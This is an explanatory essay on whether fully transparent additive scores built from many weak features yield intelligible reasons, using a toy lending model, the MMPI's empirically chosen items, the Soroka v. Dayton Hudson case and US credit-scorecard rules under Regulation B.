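# Transparent scores built from thousands of weak features: whether a fully visible model can still fail to give reasons

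## What makes a model transparent, and what counts as a reason

An additive score is calculated by multiplying each of a set of facts about a person by a fixed weight and adding the results. Statisticians call these facts features. Lenders use additive scores to decide who gets credit, and geneticists use them to estimate who is likely to fall ill. A score may have ten features or several million. In the larger scores, nearly all the features are weak, meaning that each one alone barely improves a prediction over chance, and the score works only because it combines so many.

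Suppose a lender refuses a borrower because his score, which draws on thousands of details of his phone use and bank transactions, is below the cut-off. A clinic tells a patient that her polygenic score, which is a weighted sum over a great many points in the genome where people differ, puts her at high risk of heart disease. The borrower and the patient both ask why. The lender and the clinic could give them every feature and every weight, and they could check the sum in a spreadsheet, but it is much less clear that this would answer their question.

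The question here is whether a model can be open to inspection in every detail and still give no intelligible reason, meaning a consideration that the borrower or patient can grasp, connect to the decision, and check or dispute. People who worry about unexplained computer decisions mostly have in mind secret formulas or neural networks too complex for their own builders to follow.

### The additive score

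For a person with features x₁ to xₙ, the score S is

S = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each w is the weight on one feature and b is a constant that sets the starting point. The lender or the clinic then compares S with a cut-off. A very small lender might add 10 points for every year an applicant has held the same job and take away 30 for every late payment. An applicant with four years in the job and three late payments scores 40 − 90 = −50, and anyone can see that the late payments did it.

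In *ML interpretability* (2024), the philosopher Tim Räz gives several reasons why people find formulas of this kind so easy to grasp. Two matter most here. First, the features do not interact, so a late payment lowers the score by 30 points whatever the applicant's job history. Second, the same change in a feature moves the score by the same amount everywhere, so anyone who understands the score at one point understands it at every point. Neither property depends on the number of features, so a score over two million features has both.

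In this report, a model is transparent if its features, its weights and the rule that combines them can all be inspected. Who has permission to inspect them is a separate question, and often a commercial one.

### Lipton's three levels

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton objected that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Part of what they meant was transparency, which he divided into three levels.

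The strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can contemplate the whole model at once, or at least work through every step from the inputs and weights to the prediction in a reasonable time. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the vagueness covers only a few orders of magnitude. A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A weight on "number of late payments" meets this requirement, but a weight on an anonymous or heavily processed feature does not, because nobody can say what the feature represents. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

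Lipton qualified the reputation of linear models as interpretable. He pointed out that a linear model loses simulatability when it has very many features, and decomposability when its features are heavily engineered. A large enough linear model could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, saw problems with interpretability starting at hundreds of features, at least when the features also interact.

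Räz replied that every kind of model, not just a linear one, gets harder to understand as inputs are added. It is therefore better to say that interpretability declines gradually, perhaps to a threshold below which people can't understand the model at all. This seems right, but it does little to help the borrower. With several thousand features, he is left with several thousand facts of the form "if this goes up by one, the score goes up by 0.3".

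Decomposability is easier to satisfy, though partly because the standard has loosened. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, still sorts models by Lipton's levels, and it counts linear models as decomposable because each feature has a single weight whose size and sign show its contribution. Lipton also required the inputs themselves to be meaningful. He warned that even a meaningful input can have a misleading weight. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Zhang and Martinelli (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, described the related problem that data can fail in several ways to determine a single set of components for an additive model. They urged restraint in calling such models interpretable at all.

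### Inscrutable and nonintuitive

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, approached the problem from law. They started from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which separates opacity due to secrecy, the reader's lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. They argued that secrecy and missing expertise are old problems that would arise with any bureaucracy, but that machine learning is distinctive because its models can be inscrutable, nonintuitive, or both.

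A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot understand them even when they can see the whole model. It is nonintuitive when people can understand the rules but cannot sensibly explain why they hold. Selbst and Barocas use a hypothetical example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, in which marketers choose which style of shoe to advertise to someone based on the fruit that person eats at breakfast. This rule is easy to apply, but nobody could explain why it works.

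A usable description of a model's rules addresses inscrutability, but if the rules are nonintuitive, the model also needs an explanation of why they are what they are. Making the model simple enough to read is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

Selbst and Barocas listed four mathematical properties that affect whether people can follow a model: whether it is linear, whether each input always pushes the output in the same direction, whether small changes in input make only small changes in output, and how many variables it has. Before anyone applies the cut-off, an additive score does as well as a model can on the first three and fails only on the number of variables. Its rules are numerous but neither complex nor interdependent, so it lacks the exceptions and interactions that people usually associate with inscrutable models.

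### How 2,500 weak features make a strong score

Suppose a lender has 2,500 features for every applicant. On each feature, people who will repay average 0.04 higher than people who will default. Within each group, each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the others. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the two groups are equal in size, although real default rates are usually far below 50%.

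With a single feature, the lender's best cut-off is halfway between the two averages, 0.02 from each. On each bell curve, 50.8% of cases fall on the correct side of that line, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

Now the lender adds up all 2,500 features with equal weights. The differences between the groups all point the same way, so they add up to 2,500 × 0.04 = 100. The variation between individuals is independent across features, so it mostly cancels, and its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of features, to √2,500 = 50. The groups' averages are therefore 100 ÷ 50 = 2 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them is one standard deviation from each, and the score classifies 84.1% of people correctly.

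Of the 2,500 features, an average defaulter is on the wrong side of the halfway line on about 1,270 and on the right side on about 1,230. For an average repayer, the figures are reversed. The typical defaulter therefore has about forty more features on the wrong side than on the right, and no particular forty features make up that surplus.

Removing any ten features lowers the accuracy from 84.13% to 84.09% and would change the decision for roughly one applicant in eighty. A score that uses only ten features is 52.5% accurate, so a short version cannot replace the full score. This is awkward for a lender who must name the main factors behind a refusal.

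The example depends heavily on the features being independent. If every pair of features had a correlation of just 0.01 within each group, the individual variation would cancel less well. The standard deviation of the sum would rise from 50 to about 255, and accuracy would drop to 57.8%. Features in real lending data overlap much more than that, and real scores compensate with unequal weights and some stronger features. The toy model is an extreme case, but it shows that adding up weak features requires them to carry mostly separate information, and such features have little in common that anyone could name.

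### What moved the score, what causes the outcome, what justifies the decision

The question "Why?" is ambiguous, and its answers can differ widely, as a well-known medical case shows. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. According to Selbst and Barocas, the pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner, and got faster and more intensive treatment when they arrived.

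Suppose an asthmatic patient asks why the model rates her as low risk. Her asthma moved the score, but asthma protects nobody from pneumonia, and patients like her do well because they are treated promptly. If the hospital proposed to send her home because of the score, nothing would justify that decision, since it would withdraw the treatment that made those patients safe.

Philosophers draw a similar line for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts. Ministers might tax sugary drinks only because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar ones. A fall in child obesity would still count in favour of the tax, but it would not be what moved them. A formula has no motives in this ordinary sense, but *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving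 Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a less demanding sense, in which a system's motivating reasons are whatever information plays the right role in determining its output, with no awareness required. These reasons correspond to what moved the score. The cause of the outcome is different from both kinds of reason because it explains the default or the heart attack rather than anyone's decision, though it is often what a patient most wants to hear about.

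A list of each weight multiplied by its feature value shows completely and exactly what moved an additive score, but the list is long. One formal way to try to shorten it is to look for a "sufficient reason", a subset of the features that fixes the decision whatever values the remaining features take. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that finding the smallest such subset can be computationally intractable for some additive models, such as those that pass each input through a neural network. It is easy when every feature takes one of a few set values.

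Suppose the 2,500 features are yes-or-no questions, each answer adds +1 or −1 to the score, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is below zero. The smallest sufficient reason for a refusal then always contains 1,251 answers, because with any fewer, the remaining answers could bring the total to zero or above. The lender can produce this list instantly, and it meets the definition of a reason, but the borrower can do nothing with it.

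Baum and colleagues were more hopeful about explaining complex systems. They noted that people may act on many considerations and still explain themselves by citing one or two, so a system could use far more information than a person can and still be explained simply. The explanation would cite the most relevant considerations, with the rest available on request. This works when a few considerations matter much more than the others. But in the 2,500-feature model, even a very unusual value on one feature moves the total score by only 3 or 4 points, while the standard deviation of the total is 50.

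Explaining a decision by its causes does not guarantee a shorter explanation. Selbst and Barocas observed that the causes of a person's behaviour can be as elaborate and surprising as any correlation, since mood, sleep and food all play some part in what people do. The lender may say that a low total on an accurate score is enough justification, but whether a total can be a reason is itself disputed. To argue back, the borrower would need something close to what Lipton asked of explanations under the European rules proposed at the time, which were meant to make automated decisions contestable. Such an explanation should rest on falsifiable claims, and there should be some way to change the decision if those claims are false.

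### Hidden concepts, alien concepts and no concept

People often explain long sums by grouping the items. A couple with two hundred receipts from March can explain their overspending as "restaurants" if restaurants account for most of it. "Restaurants" is a nameable concept, a category people already have that summarises many items. "Late payments" is another, which summarises entries in a credit file. If thousands of weak features fell under a few such categories, the borrower could still get a reason.

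Whether thousands of weak features give a reason depends on what they measure. Together they may indicate a concept that people already understand, even if nobody put it into the model. For example, thousands of details of phone use and spending might all be weak signs of an irregular income. An analyst who notices this can tell the borrower, who can respond with his payslips.

Or there may be an alien concept, a pattern that summarises many of the features but matches no category people have. Selbst and Barocas mention that image-recognition systems may construct features with no equivalent in human thought. Baum and colleagues allow that a system might use a conceptual scheme too different from ours to translate, though they cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's doubts about whether that idea makes sense. They list it as an alternative to a simpler obstacle, that the reasons have too many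 dimensions for people to process. Unlike reasons with too many dimensions, an alien concept is compact, so researchers could label it, measure it, and perhaps learn to recognise it.

In the remaining case, no concept, human or alien, summarises the features. The 2,500-feature model is built this way. Its features are independent within each group, and all they have in common is that each is very weak evidence of repayment, the outcome the lender set out to predict. The model contains no hidden pattern for a more intelligent reader to find.

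The weights alone do not show which of these situations a lender is in. Suppose that steadiness of income slightly affects all 2,500 features, and that repayers exceed defaulters by 2 standard deviations in steadiness. If the effect is the right size, every feature again differs by 0.04 between the groups and any two features correlate within a group at only 0.0004. Each feature gets the same weight as before, so the table of weights is identical. But the borrower's question now has a short, true answer, and a lender who could measure steadiness directly would classify 84.1% of applicants correctly from that one number, against 76% from the sum of the 2,500 features. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to study how the features vary together across many people, which the borrower cannot do with a printout of the model.

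If a model relies on a hidden or alien concept, an intelligible reason may be missing because people have not yet found or learned that concept. If no concept summarises what the model relies on, there is none to find or learn. If the borrower cannot get an intelligible reason in that case, then transparency does not guarantee one, and a lender could disclose everything without giving such a reason.

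## Personality tests scored by items with no evident meaning

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, or MMPI, is a questionnaire that Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley developed around 1940 to help diagnose mental illness. On the original form, people mark 566 statements about themselves true or false, and a psychologist adds up the answers to get separate scores for depression, paranoia and other conditions. The longest clinical scale uses only 78 of the statements, so anyone can do the sum by hand. The length of the sum therefore doesn't explain any difficulty a person has in learning why a score came out as it did.

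### How Hathaway and McKinley chose the items

Earlier questionnaires relied on their makers' judgement about what each answer meant, and that judgement was often wrong. The textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF* describes how Landis and Katz checked one of them, the Bernreuter Personality Inventory, in 1934 against patients with known diagnoses. When asked "Are you critical of others?", 69% of normal people said yes, but only 32% of neurotic patients did. Humm and Wadsworth wrote a large set of questions for a temperament scale and found that about three in four failed when tried on real groups.

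Hathaway and McKinley therefore chose statements by how patients answered them. They collected more than 1,000 statements from psychiatric textbooks, older questionnaires and clinical experience, and cut them to 504. For their first scale, hypochondriasis, they found 50 patients who worried abnormally about their health and had no complicating illness, and compared their answers with those of several other groups. The main comparison group was 724 friends and relatives of hospital patients in Minneapolis. A statement went on the provisional list if the share of patients answering "true" differed from the share in the comparison groups by at least two standard errors. The standard error measures how much such a difference varies by chance.

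The chapter works through two statements that resemble the real ones. Of 262 normal people, 81% said they were in good health most of the time, against 34% of the 50 patients. That difference is nearly seven standard errors, so "false" earns a point. On the other statement, 10% of the patients and 4% of the normal people said they had more headaches than most. This sounds like exactly what a hypochondriac would say, but the difference is only 1.9 standard errors and the statement fails. (The chapter prints 0.6, but its own formula and counts give 1.9.)

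Hathaway and McKinley used judgment as well as statistics to choose the statements. They removed those whose scored answer very few patients gave, those that seemed to reflect marital or social status, and a few that they judged irrelevant to hypochondriasis after reading them, which left 55. They tried several ways of weighting the answers and found that none worked better than giving each answer one point. After removing more statements, they ended with 33.

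Some of the items probably passed by chance. Even if none of the 504 statements had been related to hypochondriasis, about 23 would have differed by at least two standard errors in a single comparison. Requiring a difference from several groups removes many of these, but every comparison used the same 50 patients, so an item could pass them all because of a peculiarity of those patients. An item with no evident meaning may therefore reflect a sign of illness that nobody yet understands, or only the particular patients sampled.

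### Scoring a scale by hand

The original depression scale has 60 items. A person gets one point for answering "true" to "I cry easily" and one point each for answering "false" to "I sometimes tease animals" and "I go to church almost every week". The psychologist counts the points and compares the total with those of the normal group.

This score meets Lipton's strictest standard of transparency, because a person can work through every step in a few minutes and every input is a plain English sentence. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, it is nonintuitive but not inscrutable. The link between crying easily and depression is obvious, but the other two answers need explaining. Perhaps depressed people lack the energy to tease a dog or get to church. But we could explain the opposite answers just as easily by saying that depressed people are irritable and turn to religion for comfort.

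According to *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, a high score on the hypochondriasis scale supports only the claim that a client answers the way the original patients did, not that he is hypochondriacal. Psychologists began numbering the scales instead of naming them partly to avoid this mistake. The most that a client can learn from the score itself is that his answers resemble those of 50 people who were patients in Minnesota around 1940. He can check that his answers were counted correctly. He can also protest that he is healthy, but that disputes the conclusion that he is hypochondriacal, and it is hard to see what he could say against the resemblance.

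### Meehl's defence and the demand for a construct

Paul Meehl, who developed one of the MMPI's scales for his doctorate, defended the method in 1945. *A Great Pioneer of Clinical Science Remembered* (2005) calls his article an impassioned case for building tests strictly empirically. His central point was that an answer is a piece of behaviour, which a tester need not treat as a report of fact. One person who says "I dream frequently" may mean once a night, and another may mean once a month. Schizophrenic patients in the 1934 study were less likely than normal people to say that they crossed the street to avoid meeting others. This difference made the item useful whether or not the patients really crossed the street, and the tester could ignore what the answers meant.

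On this view, items without evident meaning even had an advantage, because it is hard for people to fake their answers when they cannot tell which ones count against them.

Meehl's argument is sound as an argument about prediction. It also suited the setting, where a psychiatrist would examine the patient anyway and the score was one clue among several. But it does not support the claim that someone who loses a job because of their total score has been given a reason, and Meehl was not trying to show that.

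Ten years later Meehl and Lee Cronbach published the paper that introduced construct validity. It dealt with tests that psychologists interpret as measures of an attribute, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. They argued that psychologists need to work out which attribute accounts for the differences in people's scores on such a test, not just whether the scores agree with a psychiatrist's diagnosis. To do this, psychologists spell out how the attribute should relate to other things they can observe, then check whether the scores follow that pattern. For instance, a depression score should fall as patients recover.

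This demand applies to the total score, not the individual items, though it is often contrasted with Meehl's earlier position. A scale could meet it with the animal-teasing item still unexplained, provided the total behaved as a measure of depression should. The client would then get an intelligible reason, "you seem to be depressed", which he could dispute with his own evidence, even though nobody could explain why some of the items worked.

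### Subtle items against obvious ones

Psychologists call a test item obvious if a layperson can see how it relates to the condition being tested for, and subtle if not. People largely agree on which items are obvious. Christian, Burkhart and Gynther (1978), in *Subtle-obvious ratings of MMPI items*, had 138 students rate both answers to all 566 items on a five-point scale. The men's and women's ratings correlated at 0.94 for "true" answers and 0.90 for "false" ones. When 214 college students later did the same, 365 items came out as obvious and 201 as subtle.

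The MMPI contains items with and without evident meaning. Its makers chose both kinds by much the same rule and gave them the same weight. Researchers can score each kind separately to see which predicts better. This is rarely possible with a large additive score.

Gynther, Burkhart and Hovanitz (1979), in *Do face-valid items have more predictive validity than subtle items?*, divided the "psychopathic deviate" scale, which concerns disregard for social rules, into obvious, neutral and subtle items. They then compared each part with scores on a questionnaire about nonconformity. In research of this kind the obvious items have generally predicted better. But the comparison favors the obvious items, because a questionnaire about nonconformity is also full of obvious questions, and someone who admits to breaking rules on one form will probably admit it on the other.

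Scott, Schlottmann and colleagues, in *Treatment Correlates of the MMPI Subtle and Obvious Scores*, compared the scores with measures of how therapy went and how it turned out, which are less open to this objection. Several sets of subtle items predicted something that the other items did not, and the obvious items added information of their own. This is the best evidence here that subtle items are not just noise, but it comes from only 25 clients and 22 therapists. Because the study tested several sets of items against several outcomes in such a small group, some of the links could easily be due to chance.

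People who try to look ill tend to score lower on the subtle items, and people who try to look healthy tend to score higher. This complicates the advantage that Meehl's supporters saw in these items, that they are hard to fake. *Validity of the MMPI Subtle Items* (Hollrah, Schlottmann and colleagues, 1995) discusses the effect as paradoxical. On the animal item, for example, a man who wants to seem well adjusted will deny teasing animals, and his denial adds a point to his depression score. Some psychologists concluded that many subtle items are signs of good adjustment, which the scales count in the wrong direction.

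There is a statistical reason to expect obvious items to hold up better than subtle ones. *The Predictive Validity of Subtle and Obvious Empirically Derived Psychological Test Items* reports a study in which 100 male students took the MMPI and a nonconformity questionnaire. Outside the 50 items on the psychopathic deviate scale, 101 of the remaining 516 correlated significantly with nonconformity. Chance alone would produce about 26 at the usual 5% threshold, so most of the 101 links were probably real, but perhaps a quarter were not, and the correlations don't show which. The chance links will tend to be among the subtle items, because only the correlation supports those, whereas an obvious item also makes sense as a sign of nonconformity.

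*Construction strategies for multiscale personality inventories* (Burisch, 1978) compared three methods of building a personality test. The external method, used by Hathaway and McKinley, keeps whatever items separate known groups. The inductive method groups items that people tend to answer alike. In the deductive method, the psychologist starts from a definition of the trait and picks items that fit it. Burisch built scales by all three methods from one pool of items, gave them to 138 students, and compared each student's scores with other students' ratings of that student on 21 traits. The method made very little difference to accuracy, as Lewis Goldberg had also found in 1972, but the deductive scales were considerably shorter and took much less effort to build. Burisch's 1984 review of the accumulated comparisons reached the same conclusion, and he recommended the deductive method wherever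 there was a real choice.

On this evidence, selecting items without regard to meaning added little or no accuracy, although accuracy was the reason for doing it. Testers could favour items that made sense and lose hardly any accuracy. Still, the external method tied with the alternative, and findings about students' personality traits may not hold for psychiatric diagnoses.

The same may not hold for a score built entirely from weak features. The MMPI has plenty of obvious items that work well by themselves, so a tester who drops the subtle ones still has a usable scale. The lender in the earlier example has 2,500 equally weak features and no such group of strong ones to keep. In the MMPI, where researchers could compare both kinds of item, the ones people could understand did at least as well overall and usually better, but this result from one test doesn't show that unexplained features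 are generally bad.

### What the revisions kept and dropped

The MMPI-2, published in 1989, was a cautious revision. According to *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, the committee in charge removed 13 items from the standard scales because of their content, reworded 68 others, and otherwise left the scales much as they were.

Auke Tellegen and colleagues went much further in 2003 with the Restructured Clinical scales. They wanted to fix the overlap between the old clinical scales, which Nichols describes in detail in *The Trials of Separating Bath Water From Baby* even though he disliked their solution. Eight of the old scales drew on 259 items, and 101 of those counted towards more than one scale. Among some 52,000 patients, the average correlation between the scales was 0.59. Much of what they shared was general distress, which turns up in almost every psychiatric condition,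 so the scales were good at detecting that something was wrong but poor at showing what it was.

Nobody had deliberately built general distress into the scales, but it is a concept that can be named, as is steadiness of income, which could lie behind a lender's features. Researchers found it by studying how thousands of people's answers varied together. Tellegen and colleagues called it demoralization and gave it its own scale. They then removed the items associated with demoralization from each old scale, looked for a distinctive core among the remaining items, and searched the whole questionnaire for items that correlated with that core but not with the cores of the other scales. An item could no longer qualify merely because patients and normal people answered it differently. The new scales use about 60% fewer items than the old ones, and in a direct comparison they added somewhat more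 to the prediction of other measures.

Nichols objected that a clinical condition has more than one theme. Depression involves low mood, but also slow thinking, poor concentration and trouble with sleep and appetite, and two patients can be equally depressed without having all the same symptoms. The old depression scale covered this whole range, and he thought the narrower scales had lost it. This is a serious argument for scales with varied content, but a much weaker one for items with no evident meaning, since sleep and appetite are obviously related to depression.

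The MMPI-3, published in 2020, has 335 items. It keeps most of the restructured scales and drops all the original clinical scales. A psychologist still counts one point per answer, but the test no longer uses the original method of choosing items.

### Soroka v. Dayton Hudson

Employers also used the MMPI, and job applicants had more reason to ask what the questions were for. In the late 1980s Target Stores, owned by the Dayton Hudson Corporation, required applicants for store security officer jobs to take a test that combined the MMPI with the California Psychological Inventory. Reardon (1991), writing for the California Court of Appeal in *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corporation*, described the test's 704 true-or-false statements, which included "I believe in the second coming of Christ", "I am very strongly attracted by members of my own sex" and the statement about going to church almost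 every week. Three applicants sued in 1989. Target had hired one of them, Sibi Soroka, and rejected the other two, one of whom was a Mormon.

Target did not see anyone's answers. An outside firm of psychologists scored the test, rated each applicant on five traits, including emotional stability and dependability, and recommended whether to hire. The opinion records no explicit argument from Target that only the totals mattered, but this arrangement came close to implying it, and the trial judge was receptive. He found that the applicants had not shown that the questions were designed to reveal religious beliefs or sexual orientation, or that Target based its hiring on either. That finding makes sense if, as Meehl's defence suggests, an answer matters only for what it adds to a total.

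The appeal court rejected it. Reardon wrote that the statements were, on their face, about religion and sexual orientation, and that what the psychologists did with the answers afterwards made no difference. Under the privacy clause of California's constitution, an employer could ask such questions only if it had a compelling interest and the questions were related to the job. Target had an interest in hiring emotionally stable guards, but it had offered no evidence that an applicant's religion or sexual orientation affected emotional stability or the ability to do the work. It had made only general claims that the test related to emotional fitness and that its security staff had improved.

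The court was thus asking for a justification of particular questions, while the case for empirically chosen items justifies only the total score. Borrowers have since made a similar complaint about credit scores that count facts with no plain connection to repaying a loan. A defender of the test could have pointed out that each MMPI item had been shown separately to distinguish psychiatric patients from hospital visitors and other Minnesotans, but this didn't show that the items could distinguish good store guards from bad ones.

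Target's evidence for the total was also weak. It had never formally validated the test, and before adopting it had tried it on just 17 or 18 of its more successful officers. The applicants' side estimated that the test screened out more than six in ten qualified candidates, which Target's experts disputed. Later research on police officers gives Target little support. Butcher (2017), in an annotated list of studies on personnel screening, summarises a 2004 meta-analysis in which individual MMPI scales did not predict supervisors' ratings. It is therefore hard to infer from the case how the court would have treated a total that did predict performance. The decision also concerned what an employer may ask and did not address what it must explain.

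The state Supreme Court set the ruling aside in January 1992 by agreeing to review it. Target settled in July 1993, before the court had reached a decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Target to Pay $2 Million in Testing Case* (1993) reported a $1.3 million fund for people who had taken the test, $60,000 for each of four named plaintiffs, and legal costs that brought the total above $2 million. Target had stopped using the test in 1991. The applicants' lawyer credited the lawsuit, while a company spokeswoman cited the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Supreme Court dismissed the review as moot in November 1993, according to the published history of the California Court of Appeal's *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson Corp* (1991). That left no binding precedent on whether an employer can defend a question by its contribution to a score.

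## Credit scorecards and the legal duty to state principal reasons

American lenders were scoring applicants by adding up points long before Target tested its guards. The court in *Soroka* wanted Target to justify individual questions. A lender does not have to justify the questions on its form, but since 1977 federal law has required it to tell rejected applicants which factors mattered most to the refusal.

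### The points scorecard

Department stores once interviewed applicants to decide who should get credit. Marron (2007), in *‘Lending by numbers’*, describes credit staff who noted whether an applicant looked "shifty" or "flashy" and asked local shopkeepers what they thought of him. In the 1930s, according to Kiviat (2019), the mail-order firm Spiegel and some banks and finance companies began awarding applicants points for characteristics such as occupation, income, neighbourhood, marital status and race.

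In 1941 David Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gave this a statistical basis. He used discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher had developed to tell groups apart by their measurements, such as varieties of iris. Given records of old loans, the method finds the weighted sum of facts about borrowers that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. Fishelson-Holstine dates the first scorecards from Fair Isaac, the company behind today's FICO score, to 1958. By the end of the 1970s, according to a Federal Reserve report, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used credit scoring.

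Lenders usually kept the details of their scorecards confidential, but *Development and Interpretation of a Credit Risk Evaluation Instrument* (Willis, 1988) includes a complete card from a medium-sized bank in the mid-South. The bank supplied 500 good loans and 500 bad ones, half for building the card and half for testing it. A loan could count as bad without a default, for instance after a single payment more than 90 days late.

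An application form might contain thirty or forty usable facts, and the developer checked whether good and bad borrowers had answered differently on each one. Housing passed easily, because 70% of the good borrowers owned or were buying their homes, compared with 57% of the bad. Up to twenty facts might pass, and discriminant analysis then reduced them to a final list, in this case of nine items. Hathaway and McKinley used much the same procedure with psychiatric patients instead of bad borrowers.

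Willis gave an imaginary applicant 240 points: 60 for having paid off a bank loan, 36 for a household of four, 32 for buying her home, 25 for office work, 23 for two years at her address, 22 for having no savings account, 19 for a monthly housing payment of $600, 14 for her income and 9 for five years in her job. Every answer earns points, and a savings account would have earned her 43 instead of 22. Willis suggested that the bank approve anyone with 240 or more, refuse anyone below 170, and leave the rest to a loan supervisor.

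These features are much stronger than those in the 2,500-feature model, each of which classifies 50.8% of people correctly by itself. A lender who looked only at whether people owned or were buying their homes would have classified 56.5% of the bank's sample correctly. With all nine items and the best single cut-off, the card accepted 67% of good loans and 25% of bad ones, so it was right about 71% of the time when the two were equally common. A repaid bank loan alone is worth 46 points, nearly a quarter of the range of possible totals.

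### Capon's objection

Some of the points on the bank's card are hard to explain. Living at the same address for seven years earns 38 points, but living there for twelve earns 32. A household of two earns 52 points, the most of any size. A housing payment above $400 a month earns 19 points, while one below $200 earns only 6. Perhaps people with large payments tend to be richer, but the card already scores income separately.

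The Michigan Daily's *Scoring Points* (1988) gave students a hypothetical scorecard, adapted from Federal Reserve material and meant to show what a real one looked like. Its points for time at an address rise and fall in an odd pattern: 9 for less than a year, none for one to two years, 5 for two to three, none for three to five, 5 for five to nine, and 21 for ten or more.

Chance could produce a pattern like this. Willis advised developers to try different ways of dividing up a variable such as time at an address and keep the division that best separated good loans from bad. The more divisions a developer tries, the more likely it is that one will work only in that sample. Willis also used a looser test than Hathaway and McKinley's. A fact passed to the next stage if chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten, though discriminant analysis would then remove some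 of the chance findings. The 500 loans held back for testing could show that the total score still worked, but Willis did not use them to check the points for each answer.

Noel Capon, a marketing professor, was the best-known critic of point-scoring systems. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he accepted that point scoring might be objective but argued that it let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. In 1982 he objected that the systems had no explanation linking the attributes they scored to creditworthiness. Their developers could show only that an attribute had correlated with repayment in a sample of past loans.

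An explanation would let the applicant argue that he is an exception. Suppose lenders penalised short residence because people who move often are hard to trace. A soldier could reply that the army moves him every two years and always knows where he is. If the lender knows only that short residence is correlated with default, the soldier can't make that case, because no one has explained why short residence predicts default.

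The industry replied that it had never set out to explain anything. Lyn Thomas, a mathematician who studied consumer lending, describes the philosophy of credit scoring as pragmatic. Lenders wanted to predict who would default, so they used whatever information helped and did not try to build a causal model.

This reply is strong only if the predictions are accurate. Marron reports that researchers who followed Durand tested their models on lenders' old records and found that scoring would have avoided between 7% and 24% of the bad loans. Fishelson-Holstine also reports industry claims of lower delinquency. Willis calculated that with a cut-off of 170, his card would raise the share of applicants who got a loan and repaid it from 49% to 66%. That figure is weak because the bank had previously refused 42% of its applicants, and nobody knew how they would have repaid. Willis assumed that they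 would reach the cut-off as often as bad borrowers did, and that 90% of those who reached it would be good borrowers. The whole improvement comes from the refused applicants. Among applicants who had received loans, the card would have turned away more good borrowers than bad ones.

Still, scoring probably did predict better than a clerk's impression of who looked dishonest. The clerk's reason was bad even though anyone could understand it, so Capon's critics could fairly say that requiring explanations would not by itself have protected applicants from bad reasons. But their argument, like Meehl's defence of the MMPI, concerns only prediction.

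### What Regulation B requires

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds, and gave rejected applicants a right to reasons. Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain their refusals would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn where they fell short and could correct mistakes. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the rules, known as Regulation B, and a new version took effect with the amendments in March 1977.

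The Act helped to spread scorecards. Anne Fortney, a lawyer who worked on J. C. Penney's credit cards in those years, later told a congressional committee that firms such as Fair Isaac were offering scoring in 1977 as a way to comply. A lender could no longer award points for race or marital status, as some had in the 1930s, though the Act permits certain scoring systems to consider age. With a scorecard, a lender could show that it treated all applicants with the same answers alike. Regulation B doesn't require every commercial lender to have a statistical scoring system, though Willis believed it did, and it has separate provisions for lenders who rely on judgement.

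The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over the regulation in 2011, and its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets out the rule on reasons. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that he has 60 days to request them. The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

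A lender that uses an additive score may not cite the score itself, which would be the easiest reason to give. It has to find a more specific reason among the components of the total.

The CFPB's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets out which reasons a lender must give. They must accurately describe the factors the lender scored or considered, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the scorecard settled the decision, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the total fell in a middle band and a supervisor then refused the loan, as could happen to anyone between 170 and 240 on Willis's card, the reasons must come from both the card and the supervisor's review. A lender that refuses someone because of unpaid debts on his credit report must tell him about the debts, not just that it used a report.

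However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary therefore leaves Capon's objection unanswered, because a lender must be truthful about what moved the score but need not explain what causes people to default or why the factor justifies refusing them.

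This can mislead an applicant. Suppose a man who pays $150 a month for housing fails on Willis's scorecard, where a payment above $400 would have earned him 13 more points. If the bank gives "monthly housing payment" as one of its reasons, he will naturally think he pays too much, and he may look for somewhere cheaper. The reason is accurate, but the commentary does not require the bank to say whether a higher or lower payment would have helped.

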